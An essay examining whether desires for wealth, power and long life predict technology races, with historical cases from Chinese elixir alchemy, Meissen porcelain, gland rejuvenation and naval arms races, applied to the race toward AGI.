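# Wealth, Power and Long Life as Motives in Technology Races, and What They Predict about AI

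## The claim, its terms and how it could be tested

In a technology race, two or more actors hurry to develop the same technology because each expects to gain by being first or to lose by being late. Companies race for markets, and states race for military advantage. The most discussed race today is the one to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Writers often explain such races by people's old desires for wealth, power over rivals and a longer life.

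That explanation contains a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that wealth, power and long life recur as motives for pursuing technology. The strong claim is that these motives predict the direction and speed of advanced AI, so that an observer who knew what the builders and their backers want could forecast which systems they will build, and how soon, better than an observer who knew only the state of the science. The weak claim is easy to support but hard to use, because almost any large undertaking involves people who want money. The strong claim would help people who forecast or govern AI, but it needs much more evidence.

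### Where the idea comes from

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic statement of the desire for power in *Leviathan* (1651), where he attributed to people in general a "restless desire of power after power" that stops only when they die (chapter *Of the Difference of Manners*, Standard Ebooks edition). He argued that the cause is not always greed, because people cannot secure what they already have without acquiring more. On this account, much of the desire comes from people's circumstances, and a ruler with modest ambitions and a threatening neighbour may arm as fast as a conqueror. Hobbes also thought that fear of death disposes people to obey a common authority that will protect them. In his account, the wish to stay alive therefore works against the wish for power, whereas modern writers tend to list the two together as if they had the same effect.

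A generation earlier Francis Bacon, the statesman and advocate of experimental science, had made long life a task for research. *Francis Bacon's New Science of Life-Prolongation* (Greenberg, 2017) traces the idea from *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), where Bacon counted the shortness of life among the obstacles to knowledge, to his *History of Life and Death* (1623), a book on how to lengthen life. Bacon argued that a growing body repairs all its parts and even improves with time, so it might last for ever if its ability to repair itself did not decay. He thought the body ages because it mends some parts well and others badly. His utopian novel *New Atlantis*, published in 1627 after his death, came with a wish list for science. Its first five items are prolonging life, restoring youth in some degree, slowing ageing, curing diseases thought incurable and easing pain. According to Haycock,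 in *'A Thing Ridiculous'?*, whether people could live decades beyond the usual span was a serious question in seventeenth-century England.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari joined long life to power in his bestseller *Homo Deus*, predicting that humanity's next projects would be "immortality, happiness, and divinity", as quoted in Publishers Weekly's review. He treated wealth as the means of paying for these projects. In *The Last Days of Death*, an excerpt printed in the magazine Open, he argued that a war against death seems inevitable, given the modern belief in the sanctity of life, the way the scientific establishment works and the needs of a capitalist economy. He noted that Google had launched Calico, whose stated mission was to solve death, and that Google's venture fund was putting 36 per cent of a $2 billion portfolio into life-science start-ups. Yet he called hopes of eternal youth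 in this century premature. Medicine so far, he wrote, has saved people from early death without extending the natural human lifespan by a single year.

The philosopher John Gray, reviewing the book for the New Statesman in February 2017, objected that humanity cannot have projects because it is not an agent. Only particular people, firms and governments want things, and they want different things. This seems right, and it puts a condition on the strong claim: a motive has to belong to someone who can act on it. Gray still argued that if somebody managed to slow technology down, a rival would soon speed it up again. His view is closer to Hobbes's than to Harari's, because he explains the race by rivalry rather than a collective desire.

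Recent writing on AI brings the three desires together. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who wants governments to prevent the building of AGI, sorts the motives by who holds them. He says that until about 2020 AI was largely an academic subject, driven by curiosity. Companies then came for profit, and above all for the prospect of replacing workers outright. Labour costs make up a substantial part of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion a year, so capturing even a fraction of them would mean trillions in revenue. Governments fear that a rival who develops advanced AI first will gain an insurmountable strategic advantage. The people who deliberately aim at AI far beyond human ability hope, among other things, to cure most diseases and to stop and reverse ageing. Aguirre thinks a wish for power, meaning control over who gets the benefits, underlies all these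 motives.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives an overlapping list of motives: profit, national security, the desire for power, utopian ideals and motivated reasoning, which is the human tendency to believe whatever suits one's interests. It does not list long life separately. Both works argue against the present course of AI development, and neither measures how much any one motive contributes. Their account of the motives is a hypothesis from well-informed people that still needs to be tested.

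### The terms

A *motive* is what a person or organisation wants from a technology. An *incentive* is the reward or penalty that a situation attaches to an action, whatever the actor privately wants. People often confuse the two, which can lead them to explain an action wrongly. Harari (2017), in a talk on *Homo Deus*, gave an example without using either definition. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built massive public health systems, with hospitals, vaccinations and sewers, because their leaders needed millions of fit soldiers and workers for a strong state. An observer who inferred the motive from the result would have guessed health, when it was power. Harari also says in the Open excerpt that most scientists and bankers do not care what they work on so long as it brings discoveries and profits. If so, a laboratory could spend decades on ageing although nobody in it was especially keen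 to live for ever.

As a motive, *long life* covers curing disease, slowing ageing and living indefinitely. Writers often call living indefinitely immortality, though Harari points out that a person who never aged could still be killed by a truck. Besides wealth, power and long life, people are motivated by curiosity, prestige and fear, usually in mixtures that they could not separate themselves.

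*Direction* means which technologies people work on and build, and for what uses. *Speed* means how soon a given capability arrives. A forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the other. For example, a Victorian who expected flying machines by 1850 would have been right about direction but badly wrong about speed.

In a model of a race, the *prize* is the value that the winner gains and the losers do not. It is easy to overstate, because it includes only what the winner could keep from its rivals and customers, which might be much less than the technology's total value. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that human-level AI would have a present value of about $10 quadrillion, but that is its value to everybody. *Restraint* is deciding not to pursue a technology, or to slow it down, despite a strong incentive to go ahead.

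AGI has no agreed definition. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable tasks. Aguirre defines it as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, at or above the level of top experts. *Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Aguirre's stricter definition requires it to outperform the combined expertise of humanity. A *frontier AI company* is one that trains the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

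These differences matter most for claims about speed. Aguirre's table of terms, published in March 2025, counts chatbots available at the time as AGI in a weak sense but lists no examples of full AGI. Someone who predicts that greed will bring AGI soon is therefore claiming very little unless they specify a definition.

### Three links

The strong claim is really a chain, and the evidence can test it a link at a time:

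1. Desire brings resources: people who want something from a technology, or expect others to pay for it, put money, talent and political support behind it.
2. Resources bring progress: the money and talent produce working technology sooner than it would otherwise have come.
3. Progress goes where the desire pointed: the technology that emerges does what its backers wanted from it.

Any of these three links can fail while the other two hold. A king can want gold and pay nobody to make it, a well-funded laboratory can find nothing, and a research programme can succeed at something its sponsors never asked for. The strong claim needs all three links, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each link held seven times in ten, given that the earlier ones had held, the full chain would hold about one time in three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34).

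A further complication is that resources and progress each increase the other. Aguirre describes a feedback loop in which successful AI systems attract investment, talent and competitors, who then produce better systems. When spending and capability rise together, as they have in AI, an observer cannot tell from the rise alone how much each caused the other.

### Two traps

People have wanted wealth, power and longer lives for as long as there are records. Harari holds that human bodies, brains and minds have not really changed since the Stone Age. If he is right, people had these desires long before anyone built printing presses, steam engines or computers. A motive present in every age cannot by itself explain why one technology came quickly and another never came.

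A little probability makes the point exact. Suppose someone wants to know whether a technology will succeed, and learns that people strongly desire it. By Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence,

odds after learning of the desire = odds before × (share of successful technologies that people desired ÷ share of failed technologies that people desired).

If people desired what failed as often as what succeeded, the fraction equals one and the odds do not change. The desire may still be necessary, as oxygen is for a fire, but fire investigators do not name oxygen as the cause because it is also present in houses that do not burn.

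Bacon's wish list illustrates this. He wanted all five things at once, and four centuries later they have fared very differently. Doctors can now ease most pain and cure many diseases that his contemporaries thought hopeless, but nobody has restored an old person's youth. The difficulty of the underlying biology probably explains which wishes came true, and the strength of Bacon's wishes does not.

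A defender of the strong claim could reply that the general wish for wealth may be constant while the wealth on offer varies enormously between technologies and from one decade to the next. The desire may also pass from people without money to people with a great deal of it. Or beliefs may change, as Harari argues in a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on Edge. He says that people once treated old age and death as metaphysical matters and now treat them as technical problems. He argues elsewhere that while death seemed inevitable, people suppressed the wish to live for ever or turned it towards art, war and religion.

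These claims are all better than the original because each names something that varies, which a researcher could therefore measure. But accepting them means conceding part of the original claim. In Harari's version, the explanation is a change in belief, and the desire is only a background condition. Even the belief cannot be enough, since Bacon already held it in 1623.

The other trap is that the famous examples are selected for success. Historians write about races that produced something. Few people write histories of contests that failed, fewer read them, and nobody can write the history of one that never began. If people badly wanted a hundred technologies and engineers eventually built ten, historians would then write ten books, each truthfully describing ambitious people who wanted money or victory. Someone who read all ten would see success follow strong desire every time, although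 the true rate would be one in ten. That reader would also miss any technologies that arrived by accident or as by-products of other work, with no strong desire behind them.

One version of the argument cannot be tested. Harari writes that every failed attempt to overcome death brings the goal a step closer and encourages greater efforts. That may be true of some research, but if every failure counts as progress, no result could count against the argument. To make the strong claim testable, its proponents have to specify in advance the technology, the people who want it and roughly when those people should have it.

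### Which evidence tests which link

Historical cases can bear on all three links, because a historian can often find out who wanted a technology, what they spent and what they got. But each case mixes the links together, and the selection problem applies in full. The most useful cases are therefore those where the claim seems to fail. Alchemists kept finding patrons but never made gold, which is evidence that resources don't automatically lead to progress. Technologies that governments or scientists held back despite strong incentives test whether desire leads to resources. They also test Gray's prediction that some rival will always speed things up again.

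Statistical studies of invention are less prone to both traps. An economist who compares hundreds of products or diseases can include the failures, and can test whether a larger reward draws more research and whether that research yields more inventions. Such work tests the links from desire to resources and from resources to progress, and it can show whether effort shifts towards the better-paid problem. But it measures only incentives. A rise in drug research after a rise in expected sales looks the same in the data whether the researchers wanted money, fame or a cure for their own relatives.

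Formal models start from an assumed prize and derive what rational competitors would do, for instance whether a bigger prize makes them faster or only more careless. Because the models are not observations, they cannot confirm any link. Economic models of long life similarly derive how much danger someone would accept in order to live longer, a question that Hobbes's remark about the fear of death already raises. Both sorts of model can expose a bad inference from motive to conduct, but they cannot show whether real competitors resemble the ones in the equations.

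The most direct evidence about motives is what the builders of AI have said and written, though it bears only on the start of the chain. Founders speak to investors, recruits and regulators, who each like to hear different things, so they may tailor what they say. They may also deceive themselves about their reasons, through the motivated reasoning on Bengio and colleagues' list, and then sincerely report false ones. Private messages and choices that required sacrifice deserve more weight than public essays.

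The course of AI itself is the only direct test of whether progress in the field follows these desires. If the desire for wealth steers it, companies should first build, and push hardest, systems that do well-paid work. If the desire for power dominates, there should be military uses and efforts to deny the technology to rivals. If the desire for long life dominates, an unusually large share of effort should go to medicine and ageing. These predictions differ enough that some of them could fail. But AI is a single, unfinished case, and at every step these motives must explain events better than the rival view that engineers build whatever has just become feasible and find the reasons afterwards.

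## Searches for gold and long life, from alchemy to gland transplants

For more than two thousand years, rulers and rich patients have paid people to make gold or to lengthen life. Desire clearly brought resources to these searches. Their history can therefore show whether those resources produced a working technology, and whether it was the one the patrons had asked for.

### Chinese elixirs and gunpowder

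Qin Shi Huang, who unified China in 221 BCE and became its First Emperor, spent part of his last decade seeking immortality. According to Sima Qian, a court historian writing about a century later, he sent the magician Xu Fu to sea with a large party of young men and women to find islands where immortals lived. Xu Fu eventually sailed away and never returned. The emperor also took elixirs, and in 210 BCE he probably became the first Chinese ruler to die of them. Chinese alchemists worked largely with minerals, above all cinnabar, a red mercury ore whose name (*dan*) also came to mean an elixir and alchemy itself. Many of their recipes contained mercury or arsenic and poisoned patrons who took them regularly.

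The official dynastic histories record many emperors, nobles and officials who died from taking elixirs, the last being the Yongzheng Emperor in 1735. Several ruled during the Tang dynasty (618–907). Emperor Xianzong's elixirs reportedly made him so violent that his eunuchs murdered him in 820. His son Muzong executed the alchemist responsible, then took elixirs himself and died in 824. Wuzong died the same way in 846, as did Xuanzong in 859.

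The elixir trade survived even though it was common knowledge by then that elixirs could kill. This was probably partly because patrons imagined a prize with no upper limit, so even a slim chance of it seemed worth a serious risk. Muzong's behaviour suggests another reason. He blamed his father's death on the man who had made the elixir and went on believing in elixirs. Someone who explains failures this way can keep believing however many failures they see.

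The alchemists learned a great deal about how different substances burn together. In about 318, the Daoist scholar Ge Hong described how he had tried to make gold by heating saltpetre with pine resin and charcoal. He got a purple powder and arsenic fumes. In 492 another alchemist, Tao Hongjing, noted that saltpetre burns with a purple flame. Saltpetre supplies the oxygen in gunpowder, and these men were working with it centuries before anyone used it in a weapon.

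The best-known evidence comes from a Daoist manual whose title means *Essentials of the Mysterious Way of the True Origin*. Its compiler collected thirty-four dangerous elixir recipes, three of them containing saltpetre. He warned that some people had heated sulphur, saltpetre and realgar (an arsenic mineral) with honey, producing smoke and flames that burned their hands and faces and destroyed the house.

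Historians generally treat this as one of the earliest references to gunpowder, and they date the invention to the late Tang, in the ninth century. Joseph Needham, the historian of Chinese science, explained that the honey would have supplied the carbon that gunpowder needs besides sulphur and saltpetre. The resulting powder would have been weak. The date is less certain than popular accounts suggest. Tradition credits the manual to a third-century alchemist, but most of it seems to be ninth-century work, and the text as a whole dates from about 950. The compiler was also passing on a warning about accidents that had already happened to other people. The link between alchemy and gunpowder is therefore well supported, but the inventor and the year of the invention are unknown.

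People with other motives turned gunpowder into a weapon. By the tenth century at the latest, Chinese soldiers were using it in fire arrows. They later used bombs and the fire lance, a spear with a tube that sprayed flame, and by the thirteenth century they had guns. The earliest surviving formulas for gunpowder are in a military manual from the Song dynasty, which began soon after the Tang ended.

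In the case of gunpowder, people's motives predicted how the discovery would be used far better than they predicted the discovery itself. An observer in the year 800 who knew only that emperors wanted long life would have forecast better elixirs. Asking the generals would not have helped, because they had always wanted stronger weapons but did not know that this one was possible. Once gunpowder existed, however, the generals' wishes were an excellent guide to what people would do with it.

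### Court alchemy and Meissen porcelain

European princes searched for gold in a more businesslike way. In the Holy Roman Empire, a patchwork of mostly German states in central Europe, an alchemist might sign a contract with a ruler, receive a laboratory and stand trial if he failed to deliver. The standard study, *Alchemy and authority in the Holy Roman Empire* by the historian Tara Nummedal (2007), has one chapter on alchemy as a business and another on contracts for the philosophers' stone, the substance that was supposed to turn base metals into gold. Her sources included contracts, laboratory inventories and criminal trial records, according to the summary on Chicago Reference.

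Alchemists and the princes who funded them had somewhat different aims. The alchemists hoped for spectacular wealth, according to *Alchemy and Authority in the Holy Roman Empire*, Popper's review of Nummedal's book, and they ran considerable risks to get it. The princes wanted gold too, but they also valued alchemists as suppliers of practical techniques, inventions and medicines, and relied on them to improve their political standing. Some of the money princes spent on alchemy therefore bought useful skills rather than attempts at transmutation, and historians who count it all as waste are judging the patrons only by their hope of making gold.

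An alchemist who signed a contract and failed to produce gold had broken his promise, and the prince could treat him as a fraud. In 1597, for example, Duke Friedrich of Württemberg hanged the alchemist Georg Honauer from an iron gallows in Stuttgart. But a court that convicted someone of being a false alchemist implicitly accepted that true ones existed, so a trial could ruin the man without damaging alchemy's reputation. Like Muzong, the princes blamed the alchemist and continued to believe in alchemy. It kept its patrons until the eighteenth century, when the old complaints about fraud discredited it.

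The most famous of these arrangements did produce something valuable. In 1702 Augustus the Strong, Elector of Saxony and King of Poland, ordered the young alchemist Johann Friedrich Böttger to Dresden, according to *Boettger Stoneware*, by the porcelain manufactory Meissen. Augustus, who was known for his love of gold and was always short of it, locked Böttger up and demanded a tincture that would turn base metal into gold. Böttger escaped, but the king's men brought him back. In 1704, having spent money on the work without result, Augustus put him under the supervision of Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus, a nobleman who worked on mathematics and natural philosophy.

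Tschirnhaus had been trying to make porcelain instead. European courts had imported it from Asia at great expense for some two hundred years, because nobody in Europe could make the hard, translucent kind. He had learned to make a softer imitation in France, and had built giant burning-lenses that reached the highest temperatures anyone had yet observed, according to American Scientist's *Meissen Chymistry*. He used such heat to experiment systematically on mixtures of silicates and earths. Linda Hall Library, a science library, explains in modern terms that hard porcelain requires kaolin, a white clay that does not melt, a mixture of feldspar and quartz that does, and a kiln that reaches about 1,320°C, some 75 degrees hotter than most earthenware requires. The feldspar and quartz melt and turn to glass around the clay.

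Böttger showed no interest in porcelain at first. By September 1707, having made no gold and fearing for his life, he had begun to cooperate. In a note dated 15 January 1708, he called the day's results "optimally white and translucent", Deutsche Welle reports in *European Porcelain Celebrates 300 Years*. Tschirnhaus died that October, and the factory opened at Meissen in 1710.

People have argued ever since about who deserves the credit. The Metropolitan Museum of Art's *German and Austrian Porcelain in the Eighteenth Century* names Böttger as the discoverer and dates the discovery to 1709, after Tschirnhaus's death. But Linda Hall Library says that Tschirnhaus made the discovery shortly before he died, that Böttger claimed it for himself, and that most scholars now favour Tschirnhaus. Tschirnhaus had shown a sample of what he called porcelain to the secretary of the philosopher Leibniz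 as early as 1704, and had proposed a porcelain factory to Augustus, who turned him down. According to the encyclopedia article *Ehrenfried Walther von Tschirnhaus*, someone who had the secret recipe confirmed that it was Tschirnhaus's and not Böttger's, and the factory's general secretary said much the same that year.

Tschirnhaus seems to have the better claim to the idea and the method. Böttger's note of January 1708 doesn't establish which man made the discovery, because they were working together then, but it makes it hard to date the discovery to the year after Tschirnhaus's death. Böttger was by all accounts a skilled practical chemist and, unlike Tschirnhaus, he lived to see the factory open.

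The answer affects what we can learn about motives from the episode. If Böttger was the inventor, porcelain was a by-product of the search for gold. If Tschirnhaus was, it came from deliberate research into porcelain, and the search for gold contributed mainly a laboratory and the captive Böttger. Augustus had demanded gold and received a product so valuable that people called it white gold. He also loved Chinese porcelain, so he can hardly have been disappointed. But his desire for wealth was satisfied only in a loose sense, since almost any profitable invention would have satisfied it equally well. Knowing that he wanted wealth would not have helped anyone predict that the invention would be a kind of pottery.

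### Gland extracts and grafts

The search for long life resumed in the laboratory in the nineteenth century, with better science behind it. The surgeon John Hunter had transplanted testes in 1767 while studying tissue grafting. Almost a century later, the physiologist Arnold Berthold traced the effects of castration to a substance that the testes secrete, as Freeman, Bloom and McGuire (2001) recount in *A brief history of testosterone*. It was not absurd to suppose that old men lacked this substance and would benefit from more of it.

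In 1889 the distinguished French physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard, aged 72, reported in *The Lancet* that injecting himself with extracts from the testes of dogs and guinea pigs had rejuvenated him. He also reported dramatic benefits in three other men, aged 54, 56 and 68, and no effect in two men who had received only water. He had therefore considered that the injection itself, rather than the extract, might cause the benefits, but two men were too few to rule this out.

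Money does not seem to have been his main motive. He gave the extract free to doctors in several countries on condition that they told him how their patients fared. But drug companies, entrepreneurs and charlatans were soon selling potions for eternal youth. A wider practice called organotherapy spread across Europe and North America. Its practitioners treated ageing and a range of diseases with extracts of adrenal gland, pituitary, spleen, liver and spinal cord.

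More than a century later, Cussons, Walsh and colleagues (2002), in *Brown-Séquard revisited*, checked whether the original extract could have worked. They obtained testes from five dogs that a vet was castrating anyway, crushed one from each dog with distilled water, filtered the liquid as Brown-Séquard had done and measured its testosterone. The average was 112 micrograms per litre, although the strongest extract contained about twenty times as much as the weakest. At that average, the five one-millilitre injections Brown-Séquard gave himself over three days contained 112 nanograms each, or about 186 nanograms a day. A healthy man secretes about 6 milligrams a day, more than thirty thousand times as much.

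The extract contained so little testosterone because the testes release the hormone as they make it, so they hold very little at any moment, and because it hardly dissolves in water. Cussons and colleagues did not test guinea-pig extract or measure other male hormones, but they argue that neither could have made up the shortfall. They conclude that Brown-Séquard's rejuvenation was a placebo effect, an improvement that came from expecting one. The shortfall was so large that any other explanation seems unlikely.

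In the 1920s the surgeon Serge Voronoff grafted pieces of animal testes, mostly from apes and monkeys, into ageing men. His clinic was famous and his patients were often rich, but later investigators found that the grafts did not work. The immune system destroys tissue from another species unless doctors suppress the reaction, and no surgeon at the time knew how to do that.

This field did produce real discoveries. In 1891 the English doctor George Murray successfully treated a patient's underactive thyroid with an extract of sheep's thyroid. In 1935 Ernst Laqueur isolated testosterone from bulls' testes in Amsterdam, and two other chemists, Adolf Butenandt and Leopold Ruzicka, synthesised it the same year. Doctors could now give men the hormone that Brown-Séquard had thought he was injecting. It helps men whose bodies make too little of it, but trials in older men have found modest benefits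 at best, and nobody has shown that it reverses ageing, which is what Brown-Séquard wanted it to do.

It is hard to say how much the enthusiasm for rejuvenation sped this up. Brown-Séquard's announcement drew attention and money to glands. But Berthold had done the basic experiment forty years earlier, apparently with no thought of rejuvenating old men, and as hormone research matured, researchers came to see organotherapy as an embarrassment. Without a comparison between countries or laboratories that took up the craze and those that did not, one could argue as easily that it delayed the science as that it helped.

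### Why people did start living longer

While the gland doctors were failing, average lifespans were rising faster than ever before. Death rates in the Western world had begun to fall in the mid-nineteenth century, mainly because fewer people died of infectious diseases and the illnesses of infancy and childhood (Anderson, Charles and Rees, 2019, *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*).

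Saving children raises life expectancy a lot. Suppose one baby in five dies soon after birth and everyone else lives to 60. Life expectancy at birth is then 0.8 × 60 = 48 years. If only one baby in fifty dies, it rises to 0.98 × 60, or nearly 59 years, although adults live no longer than before. A physician who gave a few old emperors another decade would barely have changed the average.

Economists disagree about why fewer children died. For the best-known estimate, David Cutler and Grant Miller compared American cities that began filtering their water in different years. If deaths fall in each city soon after it starts filtering, but not in cities that haven't started yet, filtration is a likely cause. They originally credited filtration with 43 per cent of the decline in total mortality in the cities and years they studied.

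Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees re-examined the question in 25 major cities from 1900 to 1940. They added measures that others had neglected, such as sewage treatment and bacteriological standards for milk. Their working paper, *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality*, found that none of these measures had contributed substantially to the decline. They also found copying errors in the earlier data. In a brief for the Cato Institute, they reported that 79 of Cutler and Miller's 410 counts of infant deaths were wrong, and that correcting them reduced the estimated effect of filtration on infant mortality by two-thirds.

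The published version is slightly more favourable to the engineers. In *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) associate filtration with an 11–12 per cent reduction in infant mortality and find no contribution from the other measures. In a comment under the same title, Cutler and Miller (2022) acknowledged errors in their data and accepted that the effect on infants was smaller than they had thought. But they put filtration's share of the decline in total mortality at 38 per cent, not far below their original figure.

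Cutler and Miller's 38 per cent is a share of the whole fall in deaths at all ages, while Anderson and colleagues' 11–12 per cent is the amount by which infant deaths fell when a city filtered its water. The two sides still disagree, and Cutler and Miller trace much of the disagreement to two choices about the data. The first is whether to count the year a filtration plant opened as filtered, unfiltered or something in between. The second is how to estimate population between censuses, which is necessary for calculating death rates. Filtration probably saved many lives, but the results depend too much on these choices for either figure to be treated as settled.

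Anderson and colleagues suggest that better living conditions and nutrition, rather than public works, caused most of the fall in mortality, but they admit that this is an educated guess. The cause matters considerably to the argument about motives, because a city that filters its water to stop typhoid is acting on the wish for long life, in the broad sense that includes fighting disease. If Cutler and Miller are right, a deliberate effort to prevent early death succeeded on a large scale, whereas Anderson and colleagues' explanation would make much of the gain a by-product of growing prosperity, produced by people who were mostly trying to earn a living.

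Even the favourable reading gives little hope to people who seek to live for ever. City engineers succeeded at a narrow, measurable task, keeping particular germs out of drinking water. The benefit also did not depend on how badly people wanted to live. NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* reports that the economic historian Werner Troesken found that bacteria in city water were more strongly associated with deaths among Black residents than among White ones. One possible explanation is that Black families, who presumably wanted their children to survive as much as anyone did, could not afford to boil or disinfect their water before the city treated it for everybody.

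### The comparison of AI with alchemy

Several writers have compared today's AI research with alchemy, though they do not all mean the same thing. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a halt to work on superintelligence, call one chapter "An Alchemy, Not a Science". Their companion page, *Resources for Chapter 11*, makes clear that the chapter is about alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue what its makers intend. They complain that the optimists at AI companies talk like alchemists announcing grand principles for turning lead into gold, rather than like engineers who respect the difficulty of the job.

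*More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review for the magazine Asterisk, replies that this is wrong about alchemists. She says their texts were painfully specific, and that Isaac Newton's alchemical writing reads much like the rest of his work. When a defender of the book suggested that it meant a mixture of detailed know-how, ignorance of general principles and overconfidence, Collier answered that the alchemists had cared about general principles too and were no more arrogant than other scholars of their day. She seems to be right about the history. Böttger certainly did not lack practical detail. But the defender still has a serious point, because someone can be very good at recipes without knowing why they work.

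A good deal of AI research fits that description. In 2018 Willison quoted a researcher who said that people building AI relied on hearsay, as medieval alchemists had. Willison also quoted François Chollet, then at Google, who complained of "folklore and magic spells". Nguyen (2026), writing from Google DeepMind, also describes the field's experiments as "alchemical" in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that AI has advanced because researchers try things and keep whatever scores well, while their understanding lags behind. In deep learning, the method behind modern AI, a training process adjusts the enormous number of values inside a network until it performs well. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are more hopeful about theory, but they agree that researchers still find their training methods largely by trial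 and error and that theory has little part in the daily work.

Yet successful engineering, like alchemy, has sometimes begun without a theory. Simon and colleagues point out that engineers built steam engines before physicists had worked out thermodynamics, the science of heat and work, and that aeroplanes likewise came from trial and error before there was a mature theory of flight. Inventions that worked and inventions that failed both began without a theory, so the lack of one is little help in judging which kind AI is. An essayist in Nautilus, who first thought of AI as a modern philosopher's stone, read about alchemy and came to the related conclusion that alchemy led to science.

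The comparison fails most plainly over results. Assayers, who tested metals, could check an alchemist's gold, and no honest test ever found that an alchemist had made any. AI systems pass many of their tests. Nguyen notes that they can solve research-level problems in mathematics, although they may also assert that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. He adds that AI research is comparatively easy to reproduce, because other people can copy the code, the data and the trained model. Reproduction is still imperfect, since two versions of the same method sometimes perform quite differently. But researchers have also found regularities that help them plan, above all that more computing power tends to give better performance. In alchemy, spending more on furnaces did not produce metal that was measurably closer to gold.

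The best-understood reason for the alchemists' failure is physical. Elements differ in the nuclei of their atoms, which no furnace can alter, so no amount of money or ambition could have made the recipes work. Nobody knows of a comparable obstacle to machine intelligence. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that nothing in physics prevents silicon minds from matching biological ones. The lack of a known physical obstacle does not prove that superintelligence is near, or even that present methods lead to it.

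None of this quite answers Yudkowsky and Soares, who don't deny that AI works and think it may come to work far too well. Their comparison concerns control over a superintelligence, which nobody can test as an assayer tests gold, because nobody has built one. Collier replies that if AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from each generation how to manage the next. Kraus similarly finds that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems strong enough to be fatal. He also warns that historical analogies can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. Mechanize, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complains that the book relies on parables and analogies throughout. Mechanize is a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so it has an obvious interest in the matter, but its complaint may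 still be fair.

The disagreement is therefore about whether tests on today's systems carry over to much more capable ones. The history of alchemy cannot settle that, but it does offer a narrower comparison. Tschirnhaus could show people a piece of imperfect porcelain and then try to improve it, whereas Böttger had promised a substance that nobody had ever seen. AI that does mental work is like the porcelain, because it already exists and can be improved. AI that ends old age and superintelligence that reliably obeys its owners are still only promises, and the money people have spent on AI is no evidence that either is possible.

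## Races for military power: battleships, the atomic bomb and missiles

A fleet is strong or weak only in comparison with other fleets, whereas a prince who wanted gold could pay an alchemist without thinking about anybody else's gold. When a government that feels threatened builds warships, its neighbour cannot tell whether it means to defend itself or to attack. The neighbour therefore builds warships too, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. It can start a race between two governments that would both be content to keep what they have, much as Hobbes supposed.

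Each side in an arms race can respond only to what it believes the other is doing. Governments hide their weapons programmes, and sometimes exaggerate them, so these beliefs are often wrong. A false alarm can increase spending as much as a real threat. Predicting the pace of the race therefore requires knowing what the competitors believe about each other as well as what they want.

### Battleships

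Germany began to build a large battle fleet under navy laws of 1898 and 1900, and was quite open about wanting power. The historian Dirk Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (1914-1918-online, 2015) describes the aims of Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme. Tirpitz wanted Germany to have two capital ships (battleships and the faster battle cruisers) for every three British ones. He hoped this would give Germany a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, so that Britain would have to accept it as an equal among the world's empires.

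In 1906 the Royal Navy completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than any earlier battleship and carried far more heavy guns. Older battleships, including Britain's, were suddenly much less valuable. Germany's 1906 navy law provided for three large ships of the new type each year, and its 1908 law raised this to four a year for the next four years.

Parliament approved only two capital ships for 1908–09. During the "Navy Scare" of 1909, many people in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building ships faster than its laws allowed. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, Parliament authorised eight ships for 1909–10 and would have cancelled four of them if Germany had agreed to negotiate. Britain had laid down all eight by May 1910. The original *Dreadnought* had cost about £1.8 million, so the eight would cost at least £14 million. The Liberal government raised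 the money with new taxes, even though its budget provoked a constitutional crisis.

Germany could not match this. When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction and Germany had 26, short of the two-thirds of Britain's strength that Tirpitz had planned for. Bönker attributes the result largely to money. Domestic politics made it increasingly difficult to raise taxes for the navy, and more and more critics argued that Britain was richer and that Germany should put its army first. He thinks the race was decided almost as soon as it began, and that clear-headed people on both sides could see this. The German navy's leaders still had not admitted defeat by 1914.

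Tirpitz had also wrongly assumed that a large German fleet would frighten Britain into concessions. Instead, Britain settled its quarrels with France and brought ships home. History of War's *German Battleship Classes of the First World War* counts 16 British battleships in home waters at the start of 1904 and 25 by the end of 1905.

The desire for power explains why Britain and Germany spent so much on battleships, but Britain won because it could raise more money. Other motives also kept the race going after its result was clear. Shipbuilders and their suppliers wanted orders, and the public in both countries had come to see a great navy as a mark of a great nation. When the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin in February 1912 to discuss limits, Tirpitz blocked any agreement that would have satisfied both sides.

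Historians no longer agree on how much of Britain's shipbuilding was a response to Germany. Bönker reports that specialists on Germany still regard its challenge as serious, but many historians of the Royal Navy now consider it less important. Until well after 1906, British planners worried more about France and Russia, and they had a worldwide empire to defend. If the naval historians are right, the usual story of two rivals matching each other ship for ship is too simple.

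### The atomic bomb

In the winter of 1938–39, the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, with help from the exiled physicist Lise Meitner, discovered that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. This discovery, which made the atomic bomb possible, did not come from a search for weapons. Physicists in many countries immediately set out to understand the process, according to the historian Mark Walker's overview for the Deutsches Museum.

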